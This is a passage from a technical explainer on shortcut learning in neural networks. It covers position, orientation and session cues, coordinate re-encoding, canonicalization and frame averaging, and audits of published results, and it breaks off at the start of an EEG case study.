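# Shortcut learning from position, orientation and session cues, and whether changing the coordinate frame removes it

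## What shortcuts are, and what it means to describe an input without a fixed frame

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to solve its task by a rule, called a shortcut, that its designers did not intend. A shortcut gives right answers on data like the training data because it relies on an unintended regularity that accompanies the right answer there, and it fails when that regularity no longer holds. For example, a network whose training images show cows only on grassland may have learned to detect grass, and then it misses a cow on a beach. Many shortcuts rely on the circumstances of a recording, such as the object's position, the sensor's angle, or the day and device of the session. For some of these, engineers have proposed rewriting positions and angles before training, for example as distances from an object instead of distances from the corner of the room, so that the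 model never receives the misleading information.

The problem is older than neural networks. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces one of its names, the Clever Hans phenomenon, to a horse that seemed to understand human language. Examination showed that Hans was reading subtle expressions on the questioner's face, and he could not answer when he could not see the face. Other research communities use the terms spurious correlations, dataset bias or simplicity bias, and there is still no standard term. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) set out to compare correction methods that researchers had developed separately under these names.

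### Telling a shortcut from the intended rule

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by the tests they pass. A decision rule is anything that assigns an output to every input, and most conceivable rules already fail on the training set. Some rules overfit, which means they work on the training set and nothing else, as when a network in effect memorises its examples. Engineers catch overfitting by testing on a random part of the data that they held back from training. Because the split is random, the held-back part has the same make-up as the rest, so this is an in-distribution test. A shortcut passes it because the regularity it exploits is present in both parts. The shortcut fails only on an out-of-distribution test, where the context has changed but the intended rule still works.

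Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. Nothing in the training data identifies it. A shortcut is therefore a mismatch between a model and somebody's purpose, and there is no reason to expect more training on the same data to correct it.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that act on language instructions, expresses the distinction in symbols. Let T be the task that the instruction names, U the visual information the robot needs for it, Z an irrelevant visual cue and A the action. In training, T and Z are statistically dependent, written I(T;Z) > 0. The intended policy chooses A from U and T, while the shortcut policy chooses A from U and Z. Training pairs task 1 with cue 1 and task 2 with cue 2, and the test swaps the cues. The experimenters count successes and also how often the robot attempts the task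 paired with the cue in training. The second count separates shortcuts from other failures, such as dropping the cup.

### The stars-and-moons experiment

The standard illustration of a shortcut also involves position. Geirhos and colleagues made 4,000 training images, half showing a star and half a moon, on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the other two. They trained a fully connected network on these images, with three layers of 1,024 units and a separate weight for every pixel in each unit. The network reached 100% accuracy in training. Its accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, on 1,000 new stars and 1,000 new moons that could appear anywhere on the canvas.

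A rule based on location has to score about that much when positions are random, because half of the shapes land in the quarters where the rule is right. If every star had been in a moon's quarter, the same rule would have scored close to zero, which is why crossed tests reveal the shortcut more clearly. The network found this rule because it is simple to compute. A single layer of weights can separate the training images by adding up the brightness in two quarters and subtracting the brightness in the other two. Recognising a star by its points, wherever it is, takes a much more complex calculation.

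The experiment also tested a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image. It scored 100% on both the training and test images. Just before the final layer, which turns the filters' responses into a classification, the network averages each response over the canvas, which largely discards where the response occurred. Geirhos and colleagues write in a footnote that such a network cannot take the location shortcut "by design", though elsewhere in the paper they say only that convolutions make location harder to use. The perfect score does not prove that the network learned shape, because the moons were smaller than the stars and a count of white pixels would have passed the same test. Removing the location shortcut left this size shortcut available, and only a further test with randomised sizes could show whether the network was using shape or size.

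### Why networks take such cues

Networks learn shortcuts partly because training adjusts them until their outputs match the labels, and any feature that predicts the labels will do. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by some of the same researchers, stresses that location and shape were both valid solutions to the training task, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape.

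Two studies measured how reliable a cue must be before a model relies on it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid textures over small photographs in ten classes and varied the probability that the texture matched the class. They then fitted simple classifiers on top of fixed, mostly pretrained networks and tested them on photographs whose texture pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy on these conflicting images was 0.569 at a match probability of 0.10, which is chance, 0.449 at 0.75, and 0.114 when the texture matched every time. Most of the drop came between 0.75 and 1, as the exceptions disappeared. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents trained by reinforcement learning to call a search tool. The agents searched needlessly on mathematics problems when a superficial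 marker in the prompt had accompanied searching in 80% or more of the training cases, but hardly did so at 70% or below. Whether that threshold holds for other cues is an open question.

Which shortcut a network learns also depends on how easy each cue is to learn. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, separated ease from reliability by making several cues equally reliable. In their training images of simple figures, colour, scale, shape and orientation varied together, so any one of them gave the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed and recorded which cue each network followed. Three quite different kinds of network all followed colour, with close to 100% accuracy when colour defined the right answer. Two ignored the other cues. The third, a convolutional network called ResNet20, also picked up some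 scale, then some shape, and orientation last.

To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue alone. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters (the adjustable numbers), scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried fully learned it. They argue that simple rules take up far more of the space of possible parameter settings than complicated ones, so training is more likely to find them.

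Orientation ranked last when the input was pixels, where a network has to work out the angle from the picture. A robot's joint angle or a compass heading is already a number, which a network can use with almost no computation, so the ranking doesn't show that orientation is a harmless cue in such inputs. The ranking did not include position, because the figures' locations varied at random. How easily a network can use a cue depends on how the input is represented, and changing the coordinates is an attempt to exploit this.

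A network can also ignore a useful signal entirely when an easier cue is available. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each input joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Each half predicted the class perfectly, but the trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their output. Larger networks and ensembles behaved the same way.

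Recent work has begun to explain this crowding-out by which feature a network learns first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The true label is −x₁x₂, which is positive when the first two entries differ, so neither entry predicts the label alone. The shortcut is the third entry, x₃, which equals the label in all but a small share λ of cases. They prove that when a two-layer network is trained by stochastic gradient descent, the weight on x₃ grows first and exponentially fast. Once x₃ lets the network classify most examples by a wide margin, those examples produce almost no further correction, and the weights that could have captured x₁x₂ stay small. The network ends up right on nearly all the examples where the shortcut holds and wrong on nearly all the exceptions, even with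 enough data to learn the true rule had x₃ been absent.

The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks to zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the true rule and still retains the shortcut.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a compatible result by a different method. In very wide networks, the training error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and κ is a constant specific to each component. Features shared by most training examples have a large κ, so the network learns them sooner. Lim and colleagues show that these features also still have more influence after training, provided the examples within each group are scattered and not nearly identical. Their theory covers linear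 networks and idealised clusters of data, and they checked the direction of its predictions on a ResNet-18 with photographs of birds and faces. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that the network learns the spurious feature first, if that feature is strong enough and frequent enough relative to the real one.

Early training does not permanently determine whether a network uses a shortcut. When Park and colleagues trained whole networks on photographs with an uninformative texture, accuracy on conflicting images was 0.305. After one further pass through data in which texture revealed the label, the networks had acquired the shortcut and accuracy had fallen to 0.047. After 48 passes it was zero.

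*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) works out when more data remedies shortcut learning. It treats learning as compression. A rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe, plus some bits per example to correct its errors, and the learner adopts the rule with the smallest total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.05 bits per example. The totals are equal at 2,000 examples, so the learner adopts the intended rule only when it has more than that.

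A third rule could recognise the recording environment from intricate traces in the input and exploit what is peculiar to each environment. If this rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes none on the examples, it beats the intended rule beyond 180,000 examples, but it will fail in any new environment. Marty and colleagues tested both transitions on handwritten digits, with colour as the simple cue and environment-specific watermarks as the complex one, and the networks switched features in the predicted order. This is a concern for session cues, because more data from the same few sessions may teach a network to tell the sessions apart.

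A preference for simple rules does not always cause shortcut learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two training algorithms on images of digits with one added pixel that revealed the label. Plain gradient descent, which has the stronger bias towards simplicity, did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature. Muon, which learns features more evenly, did better when the pixel was bright.

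Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey since revised and retitled *The Clever Hans Mirage*, group the remedies into those that change the data, the network's internal representation or the learning procedure, and a remainder for special settings. A recurring difficulty is that someone has to know the cue. Standard training minimises the average error, so it only slightly penalises a rule that fails on a rare group. One well-known correction instead minimises the error of the worst-off group, but it requires group labels in advance. Rewriting the coordinates is closest to the data methods and needs no such labels, but the engineer has to know that position or angle has no bearing on the right answer.

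### Position, orientation and session

A context feature is a fact about how or where an example was recorded, rather than the signal the model is meant to learn. Position is the clearest case. Suppose a shop trains a camera system to tell staff from customers, using footage in which the staff always stand behind the counter. The system can do well on this footage by checking which side of the counter a person is on, but it would then misclassify staff who step out from behind it.

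Orientation can be a shortcut in the same way. Volunteers record their movements to train a phone app to distinguish walking from cycling. If the walkers carry the phone upright in a pocket and the cyclists lay it flat in a bag, the app can tell the two activities apart from the direction of gravity relative to the phone, even before anyone moves.

A session cue is a feature of the data that reflects the particular recording session. If someone records healthy coughs on Monday with one phone and sick coughs on Friday with another, the microphone's hiss predicts the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which a pneumonia classifier recognised hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray. Unlike position and orientation, a session combines several factors, since one occasion fixes the device, the light, the person and the placing of the equipment. Some of the resulting cues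 are geometric, such as a change in the tripod's position between Monday and Friday, and others, such as the hiss, are not.

### The same movement in two frames

A frame is an origin and a set of axes for measuring positions and directions. Absolute coordinates are measured in one fixed frame, such as that of the room, the image or a robot's base. Relative coordinates are measured from an anchor, which is something in the scene or episode, such as the agent, an object or the starting pose. Velocity features are differences between successive positions, divided by the time between them.

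Suppose a woman takes two seconds to walk across a room with a table in it. One observer measures in metres from a corner, with the first axis pointing east and the second north. Another puts the origin one metre east and one metre north of that corner, with the first axis pointing north and the second west.

| Quantity | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the walk | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
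| End of the walk | (5, 5) | (4, −4) |
| Table | (5, 1) | (0, −4) |
| Start, relative to the table | (−3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| End, relative to the table | (0, 4) | (4, 0) |
| Velocity, metres per second | (1.5, 2) | (2, −1.5) |
| Speed, metres per second | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Distance from the table, start and end | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

The two observers' absolute coordinates have nothing in common, although they describe the same walk. If the second observer had moved only the origin, the relative positions and the velocity would have matched in both columns, because subtracting one position from another cancels the origin. Subtraction does not cancel a rotation of the axes, so velocity features don't show where a movement took place but still show its direction in the observer's frame. Speeds and distances stay the same under both changes.

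A model's output is invariant if it stays the same when the input is shifted or rotated, so that f(g·x) = f(x), where g is the shift or rotation. It is equivariant if it shifts or rotates along with the input, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x). A program that classifies an image as "star" or "moon" should be invariant to shifts. A program that reports where the star is should be equivariant, because the reported position should move with the star.

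Re-encoding means rewriting the input before learning so that it no longer depends on the choice of frame. One way is to list only speeds and distances. Another is canonicalization, which keeps more information and moves every input to a standard position and orientation. For instance, one could place the start of every walk at the origin and turn the axes until the table lies along the first axis. Both observers' figures then give a table at (3, 0) and a walk that ends at (3, 4), so a network trained on the result cannot learn which observer took the notes.

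A model trained on the re-encoded input also cannot learn whether the woman walked towards the north wall. If that is what it was meant to predict, the re-encoding has removed the necessary information along with the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues call this general fault excessive invariance, an insensitivity to features that matter. The re-encoding also removes only some of the session cues. Canonical coordinates hide the fact that someone moved the tripod on Friday, but no choice of axes removes the microphone's hiss.

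## Which shortcuts a change of coordinates can remove in theory

Whether a change of coordinates can remove a shortcut depends on how the recording context affects the data. Let z be the signal, such as a hand movement measured from a fixed mark on a table. Let g be the shift or rotation that the recording context adds, such as the offset after someone moves the tracker. The model receives x = g·z. Mouli and Ribeiro (2021) describe data the same way in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, where each input starts in a hidden standard form, the recording conditions transform it, and the label does not depend on that transformation.

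### When the context drops out

A re-encoding T removes the context if T(g·z) = T(z) for every shift or rotation g that the context can apply to the signal z. Since x = g·z, it follows that T(x) = T(z), so the model's input depends only on the signal. For example, subtracting the first value removes an unknown offset b, because it turns (z₁ + b, z₂ + b, z₃ + b) into (0, z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₁).

This is not enough if the signal itself differs between contexts. Among examples with the same label Y, the signal z must also be statistically independent of the context C. When both requirements hold, the re-encoded data for a given label have the same distribution in every context:

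P(T(x) | Y, C) = P(T(z) | Y, C) = P(T(z) | Y)

A classifier f that takes T(x) as input then has an error rate of Σ P(y)·P(f(T(z)) ≠ y | y), summed over the labels y. This sum does not depend on which labels came with which contexts, so reversing the pairing would leave the error rate unchanged, provided each label stayed as common as before.

The re-encoded data has to be independent of the session within each label, but need not be across the whole dataset. If most right-hand swipes come from Monday's session, any feature that identifies right-hand swipes also predicts Monday. A program trained to guess the session from the re-encoded data would then beat chance even if the data carried no session information beyond the gesture itself. A fair check compares sessions separately for each gesture.

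In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derive the same condition from causal assumptions. They want a model whose output would not change if only the context were different. When the label causes the input, as an intended gesture causes a hand movement, they prove that such a model's outputs are independent of the context given the label. In other cases the input causes the label, as the text of a product review causes readers to vote it helpful. If a common cause then links the label and context, the outputs must be independent of the context without conditioning on the label. The two requirements generally conflict, so enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information.

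Veitch and colleagues also show that the best invariant model for the training data can remain the best invariant model for later data. This holds if the label causes the input and the two datasets share the same causal relations and the same mix of labels, differing only in what links the label to the context. The guarantee compares the model only with other invariant models, so a model that used the context could still do better wherever that link persisted.

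### Two gestures in two sessions

Suppose a tracker measures the position of a hand along a line 50 times a second. In a right swipe the hand moves from 0 to 30 cm in 0.3 seconds, and in a left swipe it moves from 30 cm to 0. Between two sessions someone moves the tracker, which adds 100 cm to every later reading. The table lists every fifth reading.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right swipe, cm | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 100, 110, 120, 130 |
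| Left swipe, cm | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 130, 120, 110, 100 |
| Number of right swipes | 90 | 10 |
| Number of left swipes | 10 | 90 |

The rule "right swipe if the hand is below 65 cm" ignores the movement and still classifies 180 of the 200 recordings (90%) correctly. It scores about the same on a random held-out part of the data. If the next batch has 10 right and 90 left swipes in session 1, and 90 right and 10 left swipes in session 2, the same rule classifies 20 of 200 (10%) correctly.

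Differencing removes the offset. In both sessions, the hand moves +10 cm each time between the listed readings in a right swipe and −10 cm in a left swipe, so the sign of the difference classifies every recording correctly under either pairing. A network trained on the raw positions could also have learned this rule, by subtracting the first reading from the last. Re-encoding prevents the network from using the threshold but adds no new information.

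Differencing lowers in-distribution accuracy when the gestures are harder to tell apart. Suppose people swipe so sloppily that the direction of movement matches the intended gesture only 80% of the time, equally in both sessions. On the training data, the most accurate model always follows position, even when movement disagrees, because the odds that position is right are 9 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for movement. This model scores 90% in distribution and differencing scores 80%, so a team that looked only at ordinary held-out data would reject differencing. Under the reversed pairing, however, differencing raises the score from 10% to 80%. If a share p of future recordings follows the old pairing, the position rule scores p, so differencing is better whenever p is below 80%.

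The same trade-off affects methods that learn which invariances to impose. Mouli and Ribeiro train networks to be invariant to every transformation on a list unless the training data contradict it. In practice, they push for invariance as strongly as they can while keeping validation accuracy within 5% of the best. This procedure would pick invariance to shifts with clean swipes, where accuracy doesn't fall, but with sloppy swipes invariance lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, so the procedure would keep absolute position and the shortcut with it. Their theory excludes this case by assuming that the recording conditions vary independently of whatever determines the label. That assumption holds for a collection in which every photograph is upright, but not for one in which the angle is correlated with the class.

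### How the context leaks back

Differencing removes only a constant offset. If the tracker in session 2 also stretches distances by 10%, its swipes have a velocity of 1.1 metres per second instead of 1.0, and speed still identifies the session. A tracker that slides along the table at 5 cm per second adds that amount to every velocity. Noise can also identify the session, because velocities jitter more in the session with the worse sensor.

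A rotation does more damage. Suppose someone sets the tracker up on the opposite side of the table for session 2, so that right and left are swapped in its readings. The 90 right swipes from session 1 and the 90 left swipes from session 2 then all have positive velocities. The sign of the velocity is positive for 90% of both gestures, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The raw positions showed which session a recording came from, and hence whether to flip the sign, but differencing has removed that information.

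The signal can also change between sessions. Suppose the tracker has only an offset, but people have become practised by session 2 and swipe at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1.0. The rule "right swipe if slower than 1.25 metres per second" scores 90% on the training data and 10% when the pairing reverses, as the position rule did. No choice of origin or axes can prevent this, because the hands actually moved faster. Dividing each recording by its average speed would remove the difference, but it would also remove speed information that a system needs to distinguish a gentle push from a punch.

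Veitch and colleagues allow for such cases by dividing the input into three parts: one that the context does not affect, one that the context affects but that does not influence the label, and one that is related to both the context and the label. In their reviews example, enthusiastic customers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A model that must ignore enthusiasm therefore cannot use some of what makes a review helpful.

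The order of the transformations also matters if the label depends on one kind of transformation and the context adds another. Suppose the context rotates the signal z by R, and then a shift t that the label depends on is added, so that x = Rz + t. Distances from the origin do not change when the recorded x is rotated, but |Rz + t| still varies with R. Keeping only these distances therefore does not remove the effect of the context. Mouli and Ribeiro prove for finite groups of transformations that invariance to transformations of the recorded input does not, in general, guarantee invariance to the context.

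They also give a condition under which it does: the context's transformations form a normal subgroup. Shifts form one within the group of shifts and rotations, because a shift followed by a rotation has the same effect as the rotation followed by some other shift. Differencing therefore cancels an offset whether it came before or after a rotation. Rotations about a fixed point do not form a normal subgroup of this group.

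### What each re-encoding discards

The table shows the two swipes under six common re-encodings. The body frame has its origin at the person's body and one axis along the direction the person faces.

| Re-encoding | Context it removes | What it discards | Right swipe | Left swipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | Constant offset | Where the movement took place | −15, −5, 5, 15 cm | 15, 5, −5, −15 cm |
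| Subtract the first value | Constant offset | Where the movement started | 0, 10, 20, 30 cm | 0, −10, −20, −30 cm |
| Velocity | Constant offset | Where the movement started | +1 m/s | −1 m/s |
| Speed | Offset and rotation | Position and direction | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Distances between all pairs of readings | Offset, rotation and mirroring | Position, direction and handedness | 10 cm per step apart | 10 cm per step apart |
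| Shift and rotation into the body frame | Offset and rotation of the tracker | Place and heading in the room | Towards the person's right | Towards the person's left |

Subtracting the mean, subtracting the first value and taking velocities all keep the same information, because anyone who knows the timing can compute each from the others. They differ in how they spread errors. If every reading has an independent error of 1 cm, subtracting the first value leaves an error of 1.4 cm in each later position, and a bad first reading shifts the whole series. Subtracting the mean of all 16 readings leaves an error of just under 1 cm, but it can't be done until the swipe is over.

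Speed and pairwise distances remove more of the context, but they fail completely in this example because they are identical for the two gestures. The body frame keeps the gestures distinct and still works when the tracker is on the wrong side of the table, but it requires an accurate measurement of which way the person is facing. If that measurement is off by 5°, a hand 60 cm from the body appears about 5 cm from its true position.

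All six fail if the right answer depends on the place in the room. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the least error this can cause. Consider all the inputs that differ from one another only by a shift, a set that mathematicians call an orbit. An invariant model gives the same answer for the whole orbit, so it can do no better than the most common label there. Its error rate is at least the total probability of all the other labels, added up over the orbits:

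error ≥ Σ over orbits of min over y of P(x is in the orbit and its label is not y)

For example, a model might have to identify which device a person reached for. If the same 30 cm swipe ends at a lamp switch 70% of the time and at a thermostat 30% of the time, a model that sees only velocities is wrong at least 30% of the time. More data or a larger network wouldn't lower that error rate. If the task is to predict a number, the lower bound on the mean squared error is a variance. When starting positions vary with a standard deviation of 20 cm, independently of the movement, a model that predicts the final position from velocities has a typical error of at least 20 cm.

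Wang and colleagues tested the bound on points in a unit square, using networks invariant to horizontal shifts. On a fraction c of the horizontal lines, every point had the same label. On the rest, the most common label covered a fraction m of each line, so the minimum error was (1 − c)(1 − m). The trained networks' errors matched this prediction. An invariance can be right for some inputs and wrong for others. For example, when handwritten digits are turned upside down, 0 and 8 keep their labels but 6 and 9 swap theirs.

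Measuring position relative to an anchor, such as an object in the scene, can recover the lost information without bringing back the offset caused by the tracker's placement. For example, if the tracker also records the position of the lamp switch, the hand's position relative to the switch shows whether the person reached it, wherever the tracker is.

### Noise and drift

Suppose each position reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and the time between readings is Δt. A velocity is the difference between two readings divided by Δt. The variances of the two errors add, so the standard deviation of the velocity error is

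√2·σ / Δt

With a position error of 1 cm at 50 readings a second, the error in each velocity is 1.41 cm divided by 0.02 seconds, or about 0.7 metres per second. The swipes in the example move at only 1 metre per second, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, a single velocity has the wrong sign about 8% of the time. Sampling faster increases the velocity error, which reaches 1.4 metres per second at 100 readings a second.

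Taking the difference between readings k steps apart divides the error by k. With k = 5 it falls to 0.14 metres per second, but any movement shorter than a tenth of a second is blurred. A network that receives the whole series can average the velocities itself. Each error enters one velocity with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, so most of the noise cancels when the network adds them up. The noise therefore mainly affects models that use one velocity at a time. Errors that change slowly matter less, because they are nearly equal in successive readings and largely cancel in the difference. If the errors of neighbouring readings have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes √(2(1 − ρ))·σ/Δt, and for ρ = 0.9 the error in the example is 0.22 metres per second.

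Some systems have to turn velocities back into positions, for example to tell a robot where to put its hand. They start from a known position x₀ and add up the movements:

xₙ = x₀ + Δt·(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Differencing discards the starting position, so recovering positions from velocities requires getting it from another source. If the velocities are differences between recorded positions, summing them from that start cancels the intermediate readings and returns the last one. The recovered position drifts when the velocities come from a model's predictions or a separate sensor, because those errors do not cancel. After n steps of length Δt, independent velocity errors with standard deviation s produce a position error with standard deviation s·Δt·√n, and a constant bias b produces an error of b·n·Δt.

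At 50 steps a second, random velocity errors of 0.7 metres per second add up to a position error of about 0.8 metres after one minute. A bias of only 1 cm per second adds 0.6 metres in the same minute and overtakes the random error soon afterwards, because the error from bias grows in proportion to time, while the random error grows with the square root of time. Starting from accelerations is worse still, because a constant acceleration error a produces a position error of ½at². After a minute, an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 18 metres.

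### Moving every input to a standard pose

Canonicalization replaces each input with one fixed representative of its orbit, which keeps the shape of the movement without the need to sum velocities. For shifts, the representative can be the version that starts at zero. For rotations, the engineer needs a rule that finds an angle in the input and rotates the input back by that angle.

Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, give a general formula for this. Let h(x) be the rotation that the rule finds in x, and f any ordinary network. The combined model is

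φ(x) = h(x)·f(h(x)⁻¹·x)

Suppose the model has to predict a walker's next step. The rule h computes the rotation that takes the first axis to her walking direction. The inverse rotation turns the scene so that she walks along the first axis. The network f predicts her next step in the rotated scene, and the rotation from h turns the prediction back into the original axes. A classifier omits this last rotation because a class label has no direction.

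The formula hides the original angle from f only if h is equivariant, meaning that turning the scene by 30° also turns h(x) by 30°. Kaba and colleagues point out that h can be a small network of a suitable kind, leaving the harder processing to f. They also describe an alternative in which the computer tries many rotations and keeps the one that minimises a learned score. Because the search covers all rotated versions of the input, its original angle doesn't affect the result, and any network can compute the score. For images, their method uses a limited set of angles, so a picture turned by an amount between two of them does not return exactly to the standard pose. Earlier alignment networks, such as the Spatial Transformer, were not guaranteed to be equivariant, so one trained on sessions with different camera angles could leave the angle in the data.

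Even a correct canonicalization rule can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) compared learned canonicalization with training on images tilted by up to 10°, using a pretrained network and small photographs in ten classes. Learned canonicalization reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 97.0% to 93.3% but raised it on rotated ones from 57.8% to 93.0%. Training on images at all angles achieved much of that gain without canonicalization, with accuracy of 94.9% on ordinary photographs and 90.1% on rotated ones.

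A cloud of points can have several equally good standard poses. A common way to find its axes is to take the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the next largest spread. This fixes the line of each axis but not which end is positive. In three dimensions, this leaves eight candidate poses, or four if mirror images are not allowed.

Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, run the network once for each candidate and average the outputs. They call the set of candidates F(x) a frame, a different sense of the word from an origin and axes. For an ordinary network f, the averaged model is

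(1/|F(x)|)·Σ f(g⁻¹·x), summed over all g in F(x)

The average is invariant if the candidates rotate with the input. Rotating x by r replaces every candidate g with rg, and (rg)⁻¹·(r·x) equals g⁻¹·x, so the network receives the same set of inputs as before. Averaging over every possible rotation would also work, but there are infinitely many. Puny and colleagues prove that with averaging over the smaller set, the network can still approximate any continuous function that has the required symmetry. For shifts, the mean of the positions is the only candidate needed.

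### Why some standard poses have to jump

The axes of greatest spread are undefined when the points spread equally in two directions. Near such a shape, a little noise can rotate the axes by a large angle. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove that a better rule for choosing the axes cannot fix this. A continuous canonicalization under rotation, in which a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the standard pose, does not exist for two or more points in the plane, or three or more in space, measured from a fixed centre.

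One rule for putting a figure in a standard pose is to turn it until the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If the first point is 1 mm to the right of the centre and the second is 1 metre to the right, the figure is already in its standard pose. If the first point then moves 2 mm to the left, the rule turns the whole figure by 180°, and the second point ends up 2 metres from where it was. A network that uses this rule can change its answer completely because of a measurement error of 2 mm.

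The proof for rotations uses topology, but Dym and colleagues illustrate the method with a simpler case. Suppose the context adds an unknown whole number to a reading, so that 0.3, 1.3 and 7.3 all count as the same. The obvious representative is the part after the decimal point, which drops from 0.999 to 0 as the reading passes 1. Any other choice must also jump somewhere, because the distinct readings form a circle, and a circle can't be laid out along a line without cutting it.

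This limits the theory of learned canonicalization too. Kaba and colleagues prove that their combined model can approximate any continuous equivariant function, but they assume that h is continuous, and no continuous h exists for rotations of general point clouds.

Shifts do not have this problem, since subtracting the mean or the first value is continuous. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) shows that continuity matters when learning from limited data. It bounds the gap between training and test error using the number of small regions needed to cover all the inputs a network may receive. Subtracting the mean reduces this number as much as using a fully invariant network does. A canonicalization with severe jumps can leave the number as high as for a network with no invariance, at least on data near the jumps. These are upper bounds, and the actual gap may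 be much smaller. For a finite set of transformations, the numbers of regions differ at most by a factor equal to the size of the set, so the difference is small when there are only four possible orientations.

Symmetric inputs cause a separate difficulty. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so an equivariant rule would have to return both the old angle and the new one for the same picture. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to let the rule return any of the angles that the symmetry makes equivalent. This is harmless for a classifier because all of these angles lead to the same standard picture. *LexiCan* (2026) presents a rule that gives every point cloud, including symmetric ones, a single representative. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) instead allows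 a set of representatives for inputs that have no single one.

Averaging over a few equally weighted candidates does not remove the jumps in general, and Dym and colleagues prove that in the plane no finite number is enough. They instead weight the candidates unequally. Each point in the figure gives one candidate, the rotation that would bring that point onto the positive axis. The candidate's weight fades to zero as the point approaches the centre, where its direction becomes unreliable, so the average changes smoothly. Computing it takes up to n runs of the network for n points in the plane and up to n(n − 1) in space, which is 272 for a 17-joint skeleton.

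*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead lets the choice of pose depend on the network that performs the task. This can preserve continuity because the maximum of a continuous function over all rotations changes continuously with the input, even where the rotation that gives this maximum jumps.

Dym and colleagues tested how much the jumps reduce accuracy for the order of points in a list, where the same impossibility holds. They turned handwritten digits into clouds of 100 points in random order and trained a simple network to recognise them. Accuracy was 25.5% when the points were left in random order. Sorting them from left to right, which is a canonicalization with jumps, raised it to 85.6%. Their two weighted averages reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 runs of the network per digit, but only 75.5% and 74.2% with a single run.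 Sorting therefore provided most of the benefit with far less computation, and removing the jumps added about three percentage points.

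## Re-analyses of published results that relied on session, patient or recording cues

Researchers usually discover a context shortcut after publication, when someone re-analyses the data to check whether the recording conditions could have produced the score. They can split the data by context, train a model on the context alone, or alter the suspected cue. Each of these tests can mislead when used alone.

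### How an audit works

A random split puts pieces of the same recording in both the training and the test data, so a model can score well by recognising the recording. To prevent this, an auditor keeps all the data from each session, person or hospital on one side of the split. If accuracy then falls, the random split overestimated how well the model would do in a new context. The fall alone doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut or the true signal differs so much between people that training on five of them prepares the model poorly for a sixth. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may still be using a shortcut that is also present in the held-out context.

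An auditor can train a model on context alone, meaning information that should be useless for the task, such as the time of recording or the border of an image. A variant keeps the full data but replaces the true labels with arbitrary ones tied to the context. A high score shows that the context is enough to predict the labels, but not that the published model used it. A low score rules out only the cue that the auditor tested.

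Altering the cue gives more direct evidence about a particular model. If an auditor randomises a cue in the test data and a trained model's accuracy drops, the model probably relied on that cue, although accuracy may also drop because the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Retraining on altered data avoids that problem, but it measures how well a model can do without the cue. The retrained model may use another shortcut instead, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the original model ignored the cue.

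### The brain-recording dispute

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues claimed that a neural network could tell from less than half a second of EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. They reported 82.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 2.5%. The best earlier result they cited was 29% for 12 kinds of object.

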